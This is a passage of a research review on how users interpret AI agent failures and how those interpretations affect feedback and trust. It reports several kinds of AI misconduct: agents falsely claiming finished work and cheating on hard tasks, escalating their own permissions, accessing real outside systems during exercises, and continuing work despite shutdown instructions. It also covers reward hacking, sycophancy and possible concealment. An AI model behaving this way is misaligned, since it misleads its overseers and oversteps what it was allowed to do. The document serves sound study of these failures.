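Reward hacking falls somewhere between a trait and an act of will. Like a trait, it is a lasting tendency that came from training. But training selected it because it got past a check, so it can vary with what gets checked, and the model may find a new route when someone blocks the old one. Rogero cites a case in which the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions and the agents tried other commands instead, which looks like determination from the outside.

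An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, also in Rogero's review, came closer to testing for a goal. It trained versions of OpenAI's o3 to hold particular assumptions about what the user, the developer and the grader wanted, then made those wishes conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. A model that acts on what it expects a grader to reward has something more like an aim than a habit, but it is aiming for a good score rather than trying to defy the user.

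### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt sets out the best-known version of this intermediate view in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, often for long periods without supervision. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear in their reports. Greenblatt writes that if a human colleague behaved this way, he would consider them pathologically dishonest, but he adds that traits that occur together in people need not do so in AIs.

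Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a mix of drives that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think it reflects coherent hostile goals or intentional sabotage. He blames graders that couldn't properly check difficult work. As evidence, he notes that the models tended to skip the parts of a task that were harder and where an omission was less obvious. A model that merely lacked the ability would presumably fail at the hard parts too, but it would have no particular reason to skip the parts where an omission was hard to notice.

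Some of his observations support more than one reading. When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. He thinks it may have known this "at some level" when it claimed to be done, but it may instead have compared the instructions with the work for the first time when he asked. Opus 4.5 also often stopped just before its context ran out. If training had penalised running out of context, the model could have learned to stop early. That would explain why it stopped, but not why it falsely reported that it was done.

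Many people disagree with Greenblatt. He says employees of AI companies are especially likely to believe that current models try to follow their instructions. He acknowledges that he gives agents unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and he expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. He also acknowledges that it isn't always clear whether an example shows bad alignment or a lack of ability. His evidence is mostly one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced.

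Others would say he is too generous. One contributor on the LessWrong page of *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* thinks current models probably understand that their hacks go against what the user wants. The contributor finds this hopeful, because a model that knows it is cheating already has the information it needs to stop.

Greenblatt's forecasts make his view partly testable. He gives a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, but expects it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the result. That pattern would fit his account of graders. He also warns against taking better behavior as proof of better motives. A company that keeps whichever models behave well in use, while still rewarding cheating in training, could end up with models that cheat only where cheating is rewarded, as a scheming model would.

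### The case against inferring intent

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the study of scheming in AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which became famous as an invented name. But nobody had counted how often she combined signs at random, so there was no way to tell how surprising this was. Herbert Terrace later kept systematic records of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

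Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing comparisons, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that assumes a mind. Their best-known example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the website and had done the browsing, and nobody has published the full prompts. In another study, of models that cheat at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves. (They accept that o3 really did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

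An agent that breaks an instruction may be responding to a conflict between its instructions. In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to achieve its goal at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. To test whether this is resistance, Summerfield and colleagues suggest changing the cover story by giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown experiment is evidence of how models handle conflicting orders, not of a wish to survive. A user whose instruction file says "never stop until the tests pass" and "always ask before editing" has set up a similar conflict.

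They also object to words such as "pretending", which one paper on models that fake good behavior uses 137 times. They argue that a model can play many characters, and that an actor who plays a gangster hasn't revealed a wish to hurt anyone. This is a good objection to conclusions about what a model "really" wants, but it's less persuasive about agents with real tools. If an agent deletes a file while playing a character, the file is still gone, and if a model plays the same character in most sessions, users need to know about that tendency.

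Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept much of this criticism and offer their collection as a partial reply. Nobody wrote a script to tempt the agents in their incidents, so the behavior can't be an artefact of a contrived experiment. That answers one complaint but makes another worse, since a screenshot on X is even more of an anecdote than a laboratory transcript. They compare their collection to aviation's reports of near misses, which can be useful as a warning without establishing a cause. They also admit that the line between being "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred, and that the most harmful incidents may be better explained by poor understanding. (The institute that employs Summerfield and colleagues helped to pay for the work.)

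Controlled tests can give a failure rate, but none of the three collections can, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the same institute ran seven models through 122 tests in 2026 and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in ten of the runs. All but two came from one model, Claude Mythos 5. The institute called the worst sequence "potentially deceptive", and the conduct alone can hardly support a stronger claim.

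### Editing the evidence

One way to learn why an agent did something is to change its inputs and see whether it still does it. Anthropic did this in 2026, after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

In July the company had attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the systems as part of a simulation. In its later assessment, the company said it should not have drawn firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. If a model attacks a system only because it thinks the system is fake, evidence that the system is real should stop it. The researchers therefore edited transcripts from three of the incidents and ran the models again from just before certain decisions.

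| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the setting was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the system was live | It never went ahead by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
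| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It went ahead in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It went ahead in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | It never went ahead |

The two models apparently behaved alike for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. It mostly stopped when evidence contradicted that assumption, so its conduct looks like a careless mistake about authorisation. Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation, but evidence against this changed what it wrote much more than what it did, so the claim probably wasn't why it went ahead.

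Separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model wasn't simply unable to interpret the evidence. During the incident, it clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm recklessness. In law, recklessness lies between an accident and an intended harm, and it describes this case better than "bug", "trait" or "willful disregard".

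In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of its own steps had followed the reminder. The rule was in its context both times, so a user who saw only the second result could fairly say that the agent had the rule and broke it. But a model determined to defy the rule would have no reason to obey it when the reminder was new. The researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an older instruction.

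Two findings suggest concealment, though Anthropic considers both weak evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the answer as private, against 13% otherwise. Tools that read the model's internal activity also sometimes detected signs that it registered the setting as real while describing it as simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the actions themselves.

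The method has limits. Edited transcripts may look artificial, and a model restarted halfway through inherits its earlier bad decisions. Other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The comparisons are useful even if that question stays open, because they show which facts change the model's behavior.

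### Criteria for willful disregard

It is reasonable to say that an agent disobeyed on purpose if it had the rule, recognized that the rule applied, and kept breaking it when the circumstances changed. Concealment makes the case stronger but isn't strictly necessary, because an agent can defy a rule openly. Without concealment, however, the behavior isn't scheming.

An agent disobeyed a rule on purpose only if the rule was in the text that the model received just before the act. Yue's agent probably doesn't meet this condition for its first deletions, since compaction seems to have removed her instruction. The agent that reread 30 lines does meet it, but its instruction didn't specify how much to read, so it is doubtful whether the agent broke the rule.

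An agent's acknowledgement of a rule is evidence of deliberate disobedience only if it comes before the act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a case in which OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. That is far better evidence than a later apology, but it isn't conclusive, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the behavior, and a model can mention a limit without treating it as binding on the next step.

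Users' reports almost never include a test of whether the agent still breaks the rule when conditions vary. An agent that disobeys on purpose should break the rule even when someone rewords it, when it is the latest message, and when there is a permitted way to finish the job. In one rerun of the Anthropic incidents, researchers gave an internal model an approved way to abandon its impossible task shortly after it had lost its original target, and the model took it every time. A model that wanted to attack outsiders would have ignored the offer, so being stuck explains more of its conduct than a wish to do harm does. If an agent broke the rule under all these conditions, the cause could still be a strong trait, but it would be hard to say how such a trait differs from a will to disobey.

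An incomplete report is weak evidence of concealment, because agents leave things out for many reasons. A false report is stronger evidence if the log shows that the agent had the correct information. The best evidence is a step whose only use is to prevent discovery, such as widening a margin of error to make a result look honest.

Even with these criteria, users can easily mistake persistence for defiance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for very long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use, and that persistence gives such models more opportunities to do so. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* traces the behavior to training the model not to give up.

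Suppose an agent switches off a monitor that gets in the way of its task, and later denies doing so. Persistence at the task could explain why it switched off the monitor, but it doesn't explain the denial nearly as well. The denial is evidence of concealment if the record of the change was still in the agent's context when it answered, but if compaction had removed that record, the agent may have had no way of knowing that its answer was false.

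## How does the diagnosis shape the feedback users give?

One would expect users' feedback to depend on their diagnosis. A user who thinks the agent has forgotten a rule can repeat it, one who thinks the agent chose to break the rule is more likely to scold it, and one who blames the company may complain to the company instead. Hardly anyone has tested this, because studies of feedback record what users wrote, while studies of attribution record whom people blamed, usually with different participants. The study of a party game played with a smart speaker comes closest to covering both, since whom players blamed for a failed question was associated with what they asked next.

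Feedback can go to the agent during the session, to its developers through an issue tracker, or into the training of later models. A wrong diagnosis may waste only a few minutes in a session, but if it gets into training data, it can affect people who never had the problem.

### Pushback during a session

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding sessions from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and published the logs alongside their code. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected, rejected or complained about the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts and interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. One or the other happened on 50.2% of prompts. The combined figure was 44% in the first release, which had 6,000 sessions.

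This doesn't mean that agents get half of their work wrong, because the category for corrections includes messages in which the user has changed their mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A language model also sorted the prompts, and when Baumann and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 100 prompts, it correctly told pushback from ordinary prompts 79% of the time. The sample leaves out some of the worst sessions, because logs of work that a user abandons entirely never become public.

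Users may interrupt an agent even when it hasn't misbehaved. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan and ask to start work, though this step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many of those users had presumably read the plan and wanted a different one.

Users' pushback varies in how much information it gives the agent. "Actually the API uses POST not GET" supplies a fact the agent may have lacked. "I said X not Y" repeats an instruction and implies that the agent already had it. "Undo that" rejects the work without explaining what was wrong, and "same error, try again" reports a failure without suggesting a cause. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent started running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Repeating the request makes sense if the agent had lost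 track of it, but adds nothing if the agent had misunderstood the wording.

Some users turn a repeated complaint into a standing rule. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) lists a "Two-Attempt Rule", which he wrote because Claude would try five variations of the same wrong approach. He wrote another, headed "EVIDENCE-BASED BUG FIXING (NON-NEGOTIABLE)", after Claude applied the fix for one buggy function to three others that had been working, leaving all four broken. In both rules he treats the behavior as a trait to manage. The second also sounds like a reprimand, though its heading gives the agent at least some guidance on what to do differently, but only in the words "evidence-based".

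People also answer agents in public when an agent reviews their code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. GitHub lets developers mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these rates may overstate how often they agreed. Of the 15,652 comments that stayed unresolved, only 1,056 got any reply.

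The researchers read 470 of those discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the suggestion. In 112, the developer defended the code as intentional, most often because it met a project requirement that the agent couldn't see, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. Only 11 developers dismissed the comment as worthless. So developers who explain themselves mostly talk about the code, not the agent's character. Silence is far more common, though, and it could mean disagreement, lack of time or a fix that nobody mentioned. A bad review comment also does little harm, so people who have lost files may well answer differently.

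### Which corrections work

SWE-chat doesn't measure which forms of pushback lead to better work, but the experiments described earlier suggest that repeating a rule often works for a while. Restating the rule made deletions rarer in the inbox experiment, and a reminder usually stopped Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 often resumed a few steps later with the reminder still in its context, so compliance after a reminder doesn't show that an agent had lost the rule.

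Saying what is wrong also helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. One error made a database command delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve each answer, with or without a comment like one a user might make. They did the same with 1,000 answers from real conversations, using the users' own comments.

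| Answers and model | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The comments on planted errors were accurate by design, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comment. In the real conversations, an automated judge checked whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, so an answer that followed a mistaken complaint would also count as a success. The judge's verdicts on these conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment is good evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model repair its answer, but it doesn't show that users' complaints are accurate. It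 also tested chat answers, not agents at work.

There is less evidence on whether scolding helps, and the findings conflict. In "Should We Respect LLMs?" (2024), Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that rude prompts often led to worse answers. In "Mind Your Tone" (2025), Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found the reverse with GPT-4o, which answered 84.8% of questions correctly when prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. They used only 50 questions, so the difference amounts to about two questions. Neither team tested an agent that had just broken a rule.

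After several failed corrections, it may be better to start a new session with one complete request. In "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, because the models settled on an early guess and didn't recover from it. Current models are probably better at this, but the result is still a reason to consider starting again.

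Pushback can make a fault worse. During the 2026 bug in which Claude Code deleted old reasoning, a message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn. According to Anthropic, the software then dropped the current turn's reasoning too. A user who interrupted to correct the agent could therefore make it forget what it was doing.

### Where users and developers want the fix

Complaints on an issue tracker reach people who can change the product. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 reports about Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Each report had substantial discussion or a linked code change. In 255 of them, the failure appeared only when the model behaved in a particular way and the harness handled it badly. In one, the model left out a value that a tool needed,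 the harness passed the call on without it, and the user saw a raw programming error. The most common symptom, in 108 reports, was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong.

The researchers then recorded where users and developers thought the fix belonged.

| Position | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the harness, with code | 114 (proposed) | 62 (merged) |
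| Blame the harness, without code | 49 | – |
| Blame the model | 7 | 39 |
| Blame both | 5 | – |
| No clear position | 80 | 116 |
| No reply | – | 38 |

In the 255 reports that Chen and colleagues examined, users tended to ask for safeguards in the harness, while developers tended to point to the model. The paper concludes that the two groups are at odds, but they openly disagreed in only 19 of the reports. Much more often, developers discussed a report without settling where the fix should go. The counts for users are also a poor measure of what users believed, because anyone can write code for an open-source harness but users can't retrain GPT or Gemini. Someone who suspected the model could still only offer a change to the harness.

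Ten of the 19 disagreements concerned ignored instructions. In one, Codex had overwritten a user's edits without asking, and the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before applying the agent's version. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and wrote, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." In a case of false reporting, Codex said it was still working and would return with results, though its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stopped unexpectedly. The developer answered that the team could do little except improve the model through training.

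In both cases, users asked for a software fix and developers attributed the problem to the model's behavior. Both groups could be right, since the best place to fix a problem may not be where it started. A reliable check on file versions would protect the user's edits regardless of why the model overwrote them. Developers sometimes accept this reasoning. Of the 67 reports about ignored instructions, they attributed 22 to the model but changed the harness in 11, for instance to break endless loops.

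### Sixteen reports of lying

Neither of those complaints depended on the agent's intent. Taylor, in *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code*, focuses on intent and says that the agent "lied". He filed 16 GitHub issues about gaps between what Claude said and what the tool logs showed, and linked them under another issue.

In Taylor's main example, Claude announced that all seven files of a database migration had "applied cleanly" with no errors. The log showed that Claude had left one file unapplied and had never read the error log. This is solid evidence that the report was false. Taylor argues that it was also a lie, because Claude found and applied the missing file as soon as he confronted it, so it must have known about the file all along. But an agent can also look for a file after someone tells it that one is missing. Stronger evidence would be that the list of files and the record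 of the commands were both in Claude's context when it wrote the report. They may well have been, which would make the report hard to excuse, although a careless summary could still contain the same error.

Taylor has a better case that this is a trait. He found more than 130 other issues describing similar behavior, some of them from Cursor and other products that run Claude in a different harness. In Kelley's terms, the behavior stayed when the harness changed. But he was looking for matching complaints and didn't compare Claude with other models, so he can't tell whether Claude does this more than they do. He also gave the same 20 documents to four AI systems, including Claude. All four concluded that nothing in the software compares the model's claims with the record of what happened, but their agreement adds little because they had read the same evidence. Claude advised him to "lead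 with the engineering, not the anger".

That was sound advice, because Taylor asks for engineering changes. He wants the harness to reread each file after an edit, stop destructive commands, and check statements such as "I did X" against the tool log. Developers could build all of this without deciding whether Claude lied. Taylor reports no answer from Anthropic to the 16 issues, and mentions only that the company hadn't merged another user's code, which he used as the basis for one of his own checks. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the accusation helped or hurt. He also cites 874 thumbs-up on an issue about Claude apologising for a mistake and then repeating it. Those votes show that many people recognise the symptom, but they don't confirm anyone's explanation of it.

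### Reports that an AI helped to write

Many people now ask an AI what went wrong before they file a report. For example, Claude wrote Vanik's report on Claude Code. In *Copilot or Culprit*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, most of which have nothing to do with agents. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

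Whether maintainers confirm a reported bug seems to depend partly on how the reporter used AI. Among reports that maintainers had ruled on, the odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high if the reporter had used AI to help reproduce the problem, and 1.42 times as high if they had used it to help diagnose the problem. Using AI to help write the report made no clear difference. These are only correlations, and people who reproduce a bug before reporting it may be more careful in other ways.

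A bug report can correctly identify a failure but misdiagnose its cause. In reports of bugs they confirmed, maintainers rejected 32.65% of the technical claims and 33.76% of the proposed fixes. Across all reports, they rejected 59% of the technical claims disclosed as AI-generated and 55% of the rest. The gap was much wider for reproducers, the steps or code meant to trigger a bug. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 AI-generated reproducers (about 24%) and about 5% of the others.

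Liu and colleagues advise reporters to label unverified claims as hypotheses, and maintainers to ask for the original failure before any diagnosis. Maintainers asked for more information slightly more often when an AI had assisted, which the researchers attribute to the effort of separating what a person had seen from what the AI had guessed. Describing the failure first would also work well for complaints about agents. A user could start with "It reported seven files and the log shows six", which a developer can check, before raising the question of whether the agent lied.

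### Complaints as training data

Developers can also use feedback to train models. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers then use the scores to train the original model through reinforcement learning. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can train a similar scorer, and a correction typed into a chat can mark the previous answer as bad or show what a better one would contain.

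None of this identifies the part that failed. Suppose Yue had given her agent a thumbs-down after it deleted her mail. Training would apply that rating to what the model did with the text it had. If compaction had removed her instruction to wait from that text, the model would learn that deleting mail is bad even when nobody has forbidden it. It might start asking permission for every deletion, which some users would like and others would find maddening. The fault in the harness would remain. This is an inference from how the training method works, and no study seems to have traced a misattributed complaint through training to see what the model learned from it.

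Random mistakes in ratings do less harm than consistent ones. If users approve of one behavior 60% of the time and another 40%, and a fifth of all ratings are flipped at random, the approval rates become 56% and 44%. The better behavior still rates higher, but a developer needs nearly three times as many ratings to be equally sure of it. More ratings don't help if users regularly blame the model for what the harness did, because those errors all skew the ratings in the same direction.

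Researchers disagree on how useful ordinary complaints are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of feedback from two large collections of chats could improve a model. It helped on short questions that researchers had designed, but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such results understate the value of feedback, because the automated judges in these studies miss real improvements. They looked at cases where the larger model had fixed a planted error only when it had the feedback, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of them. Developers who screened complaints with a judge like that could discard the ones containing information the model lacks.

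Their own data also show why complaints need screening. A model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first answer wasn't wrong, so training on the complaint as a correction would teach the model that pasta should be vegan. Training on SWE-chat's category of corrections would cause the same problem, because it includes changes of mind.

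The best-known failure linked to user approval is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. OpenAI explained in "Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy" (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The flattery and the use of ratings in training are documented, but how much the ratings contributed is OpenAI's inference, since it changed several things at once and published no test of the ratings alone.

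With agents, users have another reason to approve of the wrong thing, because a false report of success looks the same as a true one until someone checks. Taylor nearly moved on after the agent falsely reported that all seven files had gone in. A thumbs-up then would have rewarded the false report, while an honest message that one file was missing might have received a worse rating.

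## How does the diagnosis change trust?

After Taylor's agent reported that it had applied seven files when it had left one out, he had to decide whether to believe its next report. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. How trustworthy that party seems depends on three qualities: ability, which is competence in a particular area; benevolence, which is how far the party wants to do good to the person trusting it; and integrity, which is sticking to principles that person finds acceptable. The model describes people in organisations, but researchers often apply it to machines.

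A user who thinks a bug deleted the mail doubts the agent's ability, at least with large inboxes. A user who thinks the agent knew the rule and broke it doubts its integrity, and perhaps also its benevolence, if it seemed to care more about finishing than about what the user would lose. If the user blames a trait of the agent, the kind of doubt depends on the trait. Losing track of long tasks suggests limited ability, while claiming that unfinished work is done suggests a lack of integrity. A user who suspects that the provider secretly weakened its model doubts the provider's integrity, not the model's.

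### One mistake, two explanations

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested how much the explanation matters when the act stays the same. The study showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions, the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax rules, and in others, that she had done it intentionally. She either apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

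Another 444 students saw the same interviews and then read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7 and omits the cases where she was ruled innocent.

| Accusation and response | Would hire, guilt unknown | Would hire, guilt confirmed | Perceived integrity, guilt confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 4.56 | 4.21 | 4.60 |
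| Ignorance, denial | 4.22 | 2.85 | 2.62 |
| Intent, apology | 3.57 | 4.07 | 2.63 |
| Intent, denial | 4.45 | 2.82 | 2.72 |

When nobody knew the truth, apologising worked slightly better than denial for breaches blamed on ignorance, while denial worked better for those blamed on intent, by a little over half a standard deviation. Fuoli et al., writing about companies, report that experiments on people have consistently found this pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that people don't infer much about ability from one poor performance, because a competent person can have a bad day. But people assume that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so admitting to one dishonest act does lasting damage. WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* quotes Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, as saying that after such a breach "it is very difficult to repair trust".

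The results with confirmed guilt are more relevant to agents, since a log usually shows what the agent did. In that case, students preferred to hire the accountant who had apologised, whatever the accusation. They were nearly as willing to hire her after an intentional violation as after an ignorant one (4.07 against 4.21). They rated her integrity much lower after the intentional violation but her competence higher (5.78 against 4.30), and doubts about integrity and competence apparently reduced their willingness to hire her by about the same amount. However, the ruling referred to "malfeasance" in every guilty version, which may have blurred the difference between ignorance and intent.

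### Apologies from machines

Denial seems to work less well for machines. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments with robots, reports that trust could be higher when a robot apologized and accepted the fault than when it denied it. In some conditions, denial did worse than saying nothing.

It is less clear whether an AI should blame itself when it apologizes. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had 193 people make 40 investment choices over five rounds of a stock-market game, with advice from an AI. This let the researchers track trust as it grew, broke and recovered. The AI was either human-like or machine-like, and its apology blamed either itself or outside circumstances. Trust recovered better when the human-like AI blamed itself and when the machine-like AI blamed circumstances. People may want a human-like AI to take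 responsibility as a colleague would, but accept that outside conditions can cause a machine-like one to make mistakes.

A later experiment with 150 people used the same kind of game. *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023) reports that trust fell less when people believed that an AI can improve, and when the apology blamed circumstances. Trust recovered most when people believed that an AI's abilities are fixed and the AI blamed circumstances. This makes sense because an error caused by a fixed ability will happen again, but one caused by circumstances may not. A user who sees misbehavior as a fixed trait should therefore find "I'll do better next time" unconvincing.

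*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the experiment closest to an ignored instruction. A robot departed from a person's instructions, then blamed external factors, a lack of ability or a lack of integrity, or gave no explanation. Blaming external factors repaired trust most, and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it least. So an agent that confesses "I violated it" gives the kind of explanation that repairs trust least. An explanation can restore trust without being true, so this result doesn't mean that agents should blame their surroundings. Blaming the user also differs from blaming circumstances. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or the team.

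Research has not yet settled how language models should apologise. *Who's Sorry Now* found that people broadly preferred apologies that explained the error, but disagreed on which kind suited a hallucination. The study used a single scripted apology and measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether people would rely on the chatbot again.

An apology may also be a poor guide to what the model does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies language-model agents in games where each player can cooperate or defect, and separates the decision to apologise from the next move. A model may give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then defect. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when a simpler attempt at repair fails. Yue's agent promised not to repeat its mistake, so if it did, she could blame it for the broken promise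 as well as the lost mail.

### Bad outcomes and overstepped boundaries

Users can also think worse of an agent because of their own mistakes. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted dangerous locations and advised people whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous place without the gear always killed the player's character. The robot followed a script, so people with the same version received the same sequence of right and wrong advice. Their results differed only because they made different choices about when to follow it.

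People who made more correct choices later rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for how often participants had followed its advice. The benevolence ratings included whether the robot "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me". In one experiment with 199 people, those who were right ten percentage points more often rated the robot about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the other, with 159 people, the difference was about 0.45 points. Perceived integrity rose with correct choices in only one experiment, and the evidence for a link with perceived ability was weak.

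These are correlations in data the researchers had collected for another purpose, and choices accounted for only a small part of the differences in ratings. Gurney and colleagues suggest that players' feelings about the result affected their view of the robot, or that blaming the robot was more comfortable than blaming themselves. If the same happens with agents, the bad outcome would produce the diagnosis. For example, someone who loses an afternoon because their own request was vague might conclude that the agent doesn't care about them.

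However, users may lose trust in an agent even when the outcome is good. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw for five tasks on a study computer with made-up documents and a test email account. They rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
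| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email, and the differences from the deadline, internship and submission tasks were large (effect sizes r of 0.57 to 0.64). The email differed even more from every other task in how much users wanted to be asked first (r above 0.75). The email went to another person and nobody could take it back, whereas in the submission task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before doing anything. High stakes don't explain these differences, because the researchers considered the submission task the riskiest.

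All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the message was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked first. They distinguish it from the surprise pilots feel when an autopilot does something correct that they don't understand, whereas the students understood what had happened. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" the extra file.

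This case doesn't fit any of the three readings well. Nothing broke, and the agent didn't defy anyone, because its task was to send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but had still expected it to stop for a review. The researchers associate the quality of an agent's output with ability, and its respect for boundaries with integrity. On that view, an agent can lose a user's trust by breaking a rule the user never stated and perhaps hadn't thought of until the agent had acted.

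The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. The study had no version in which the agent asked before sending, which would have separated the two causes. The effect may also have been brief, since trust returned to 3.95 on the next task if the students did the tasks in the order listed. They seem to have stopped trusting the agent to send email, without deciding that it was untrustworthy in general.

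### From one agent to all of them

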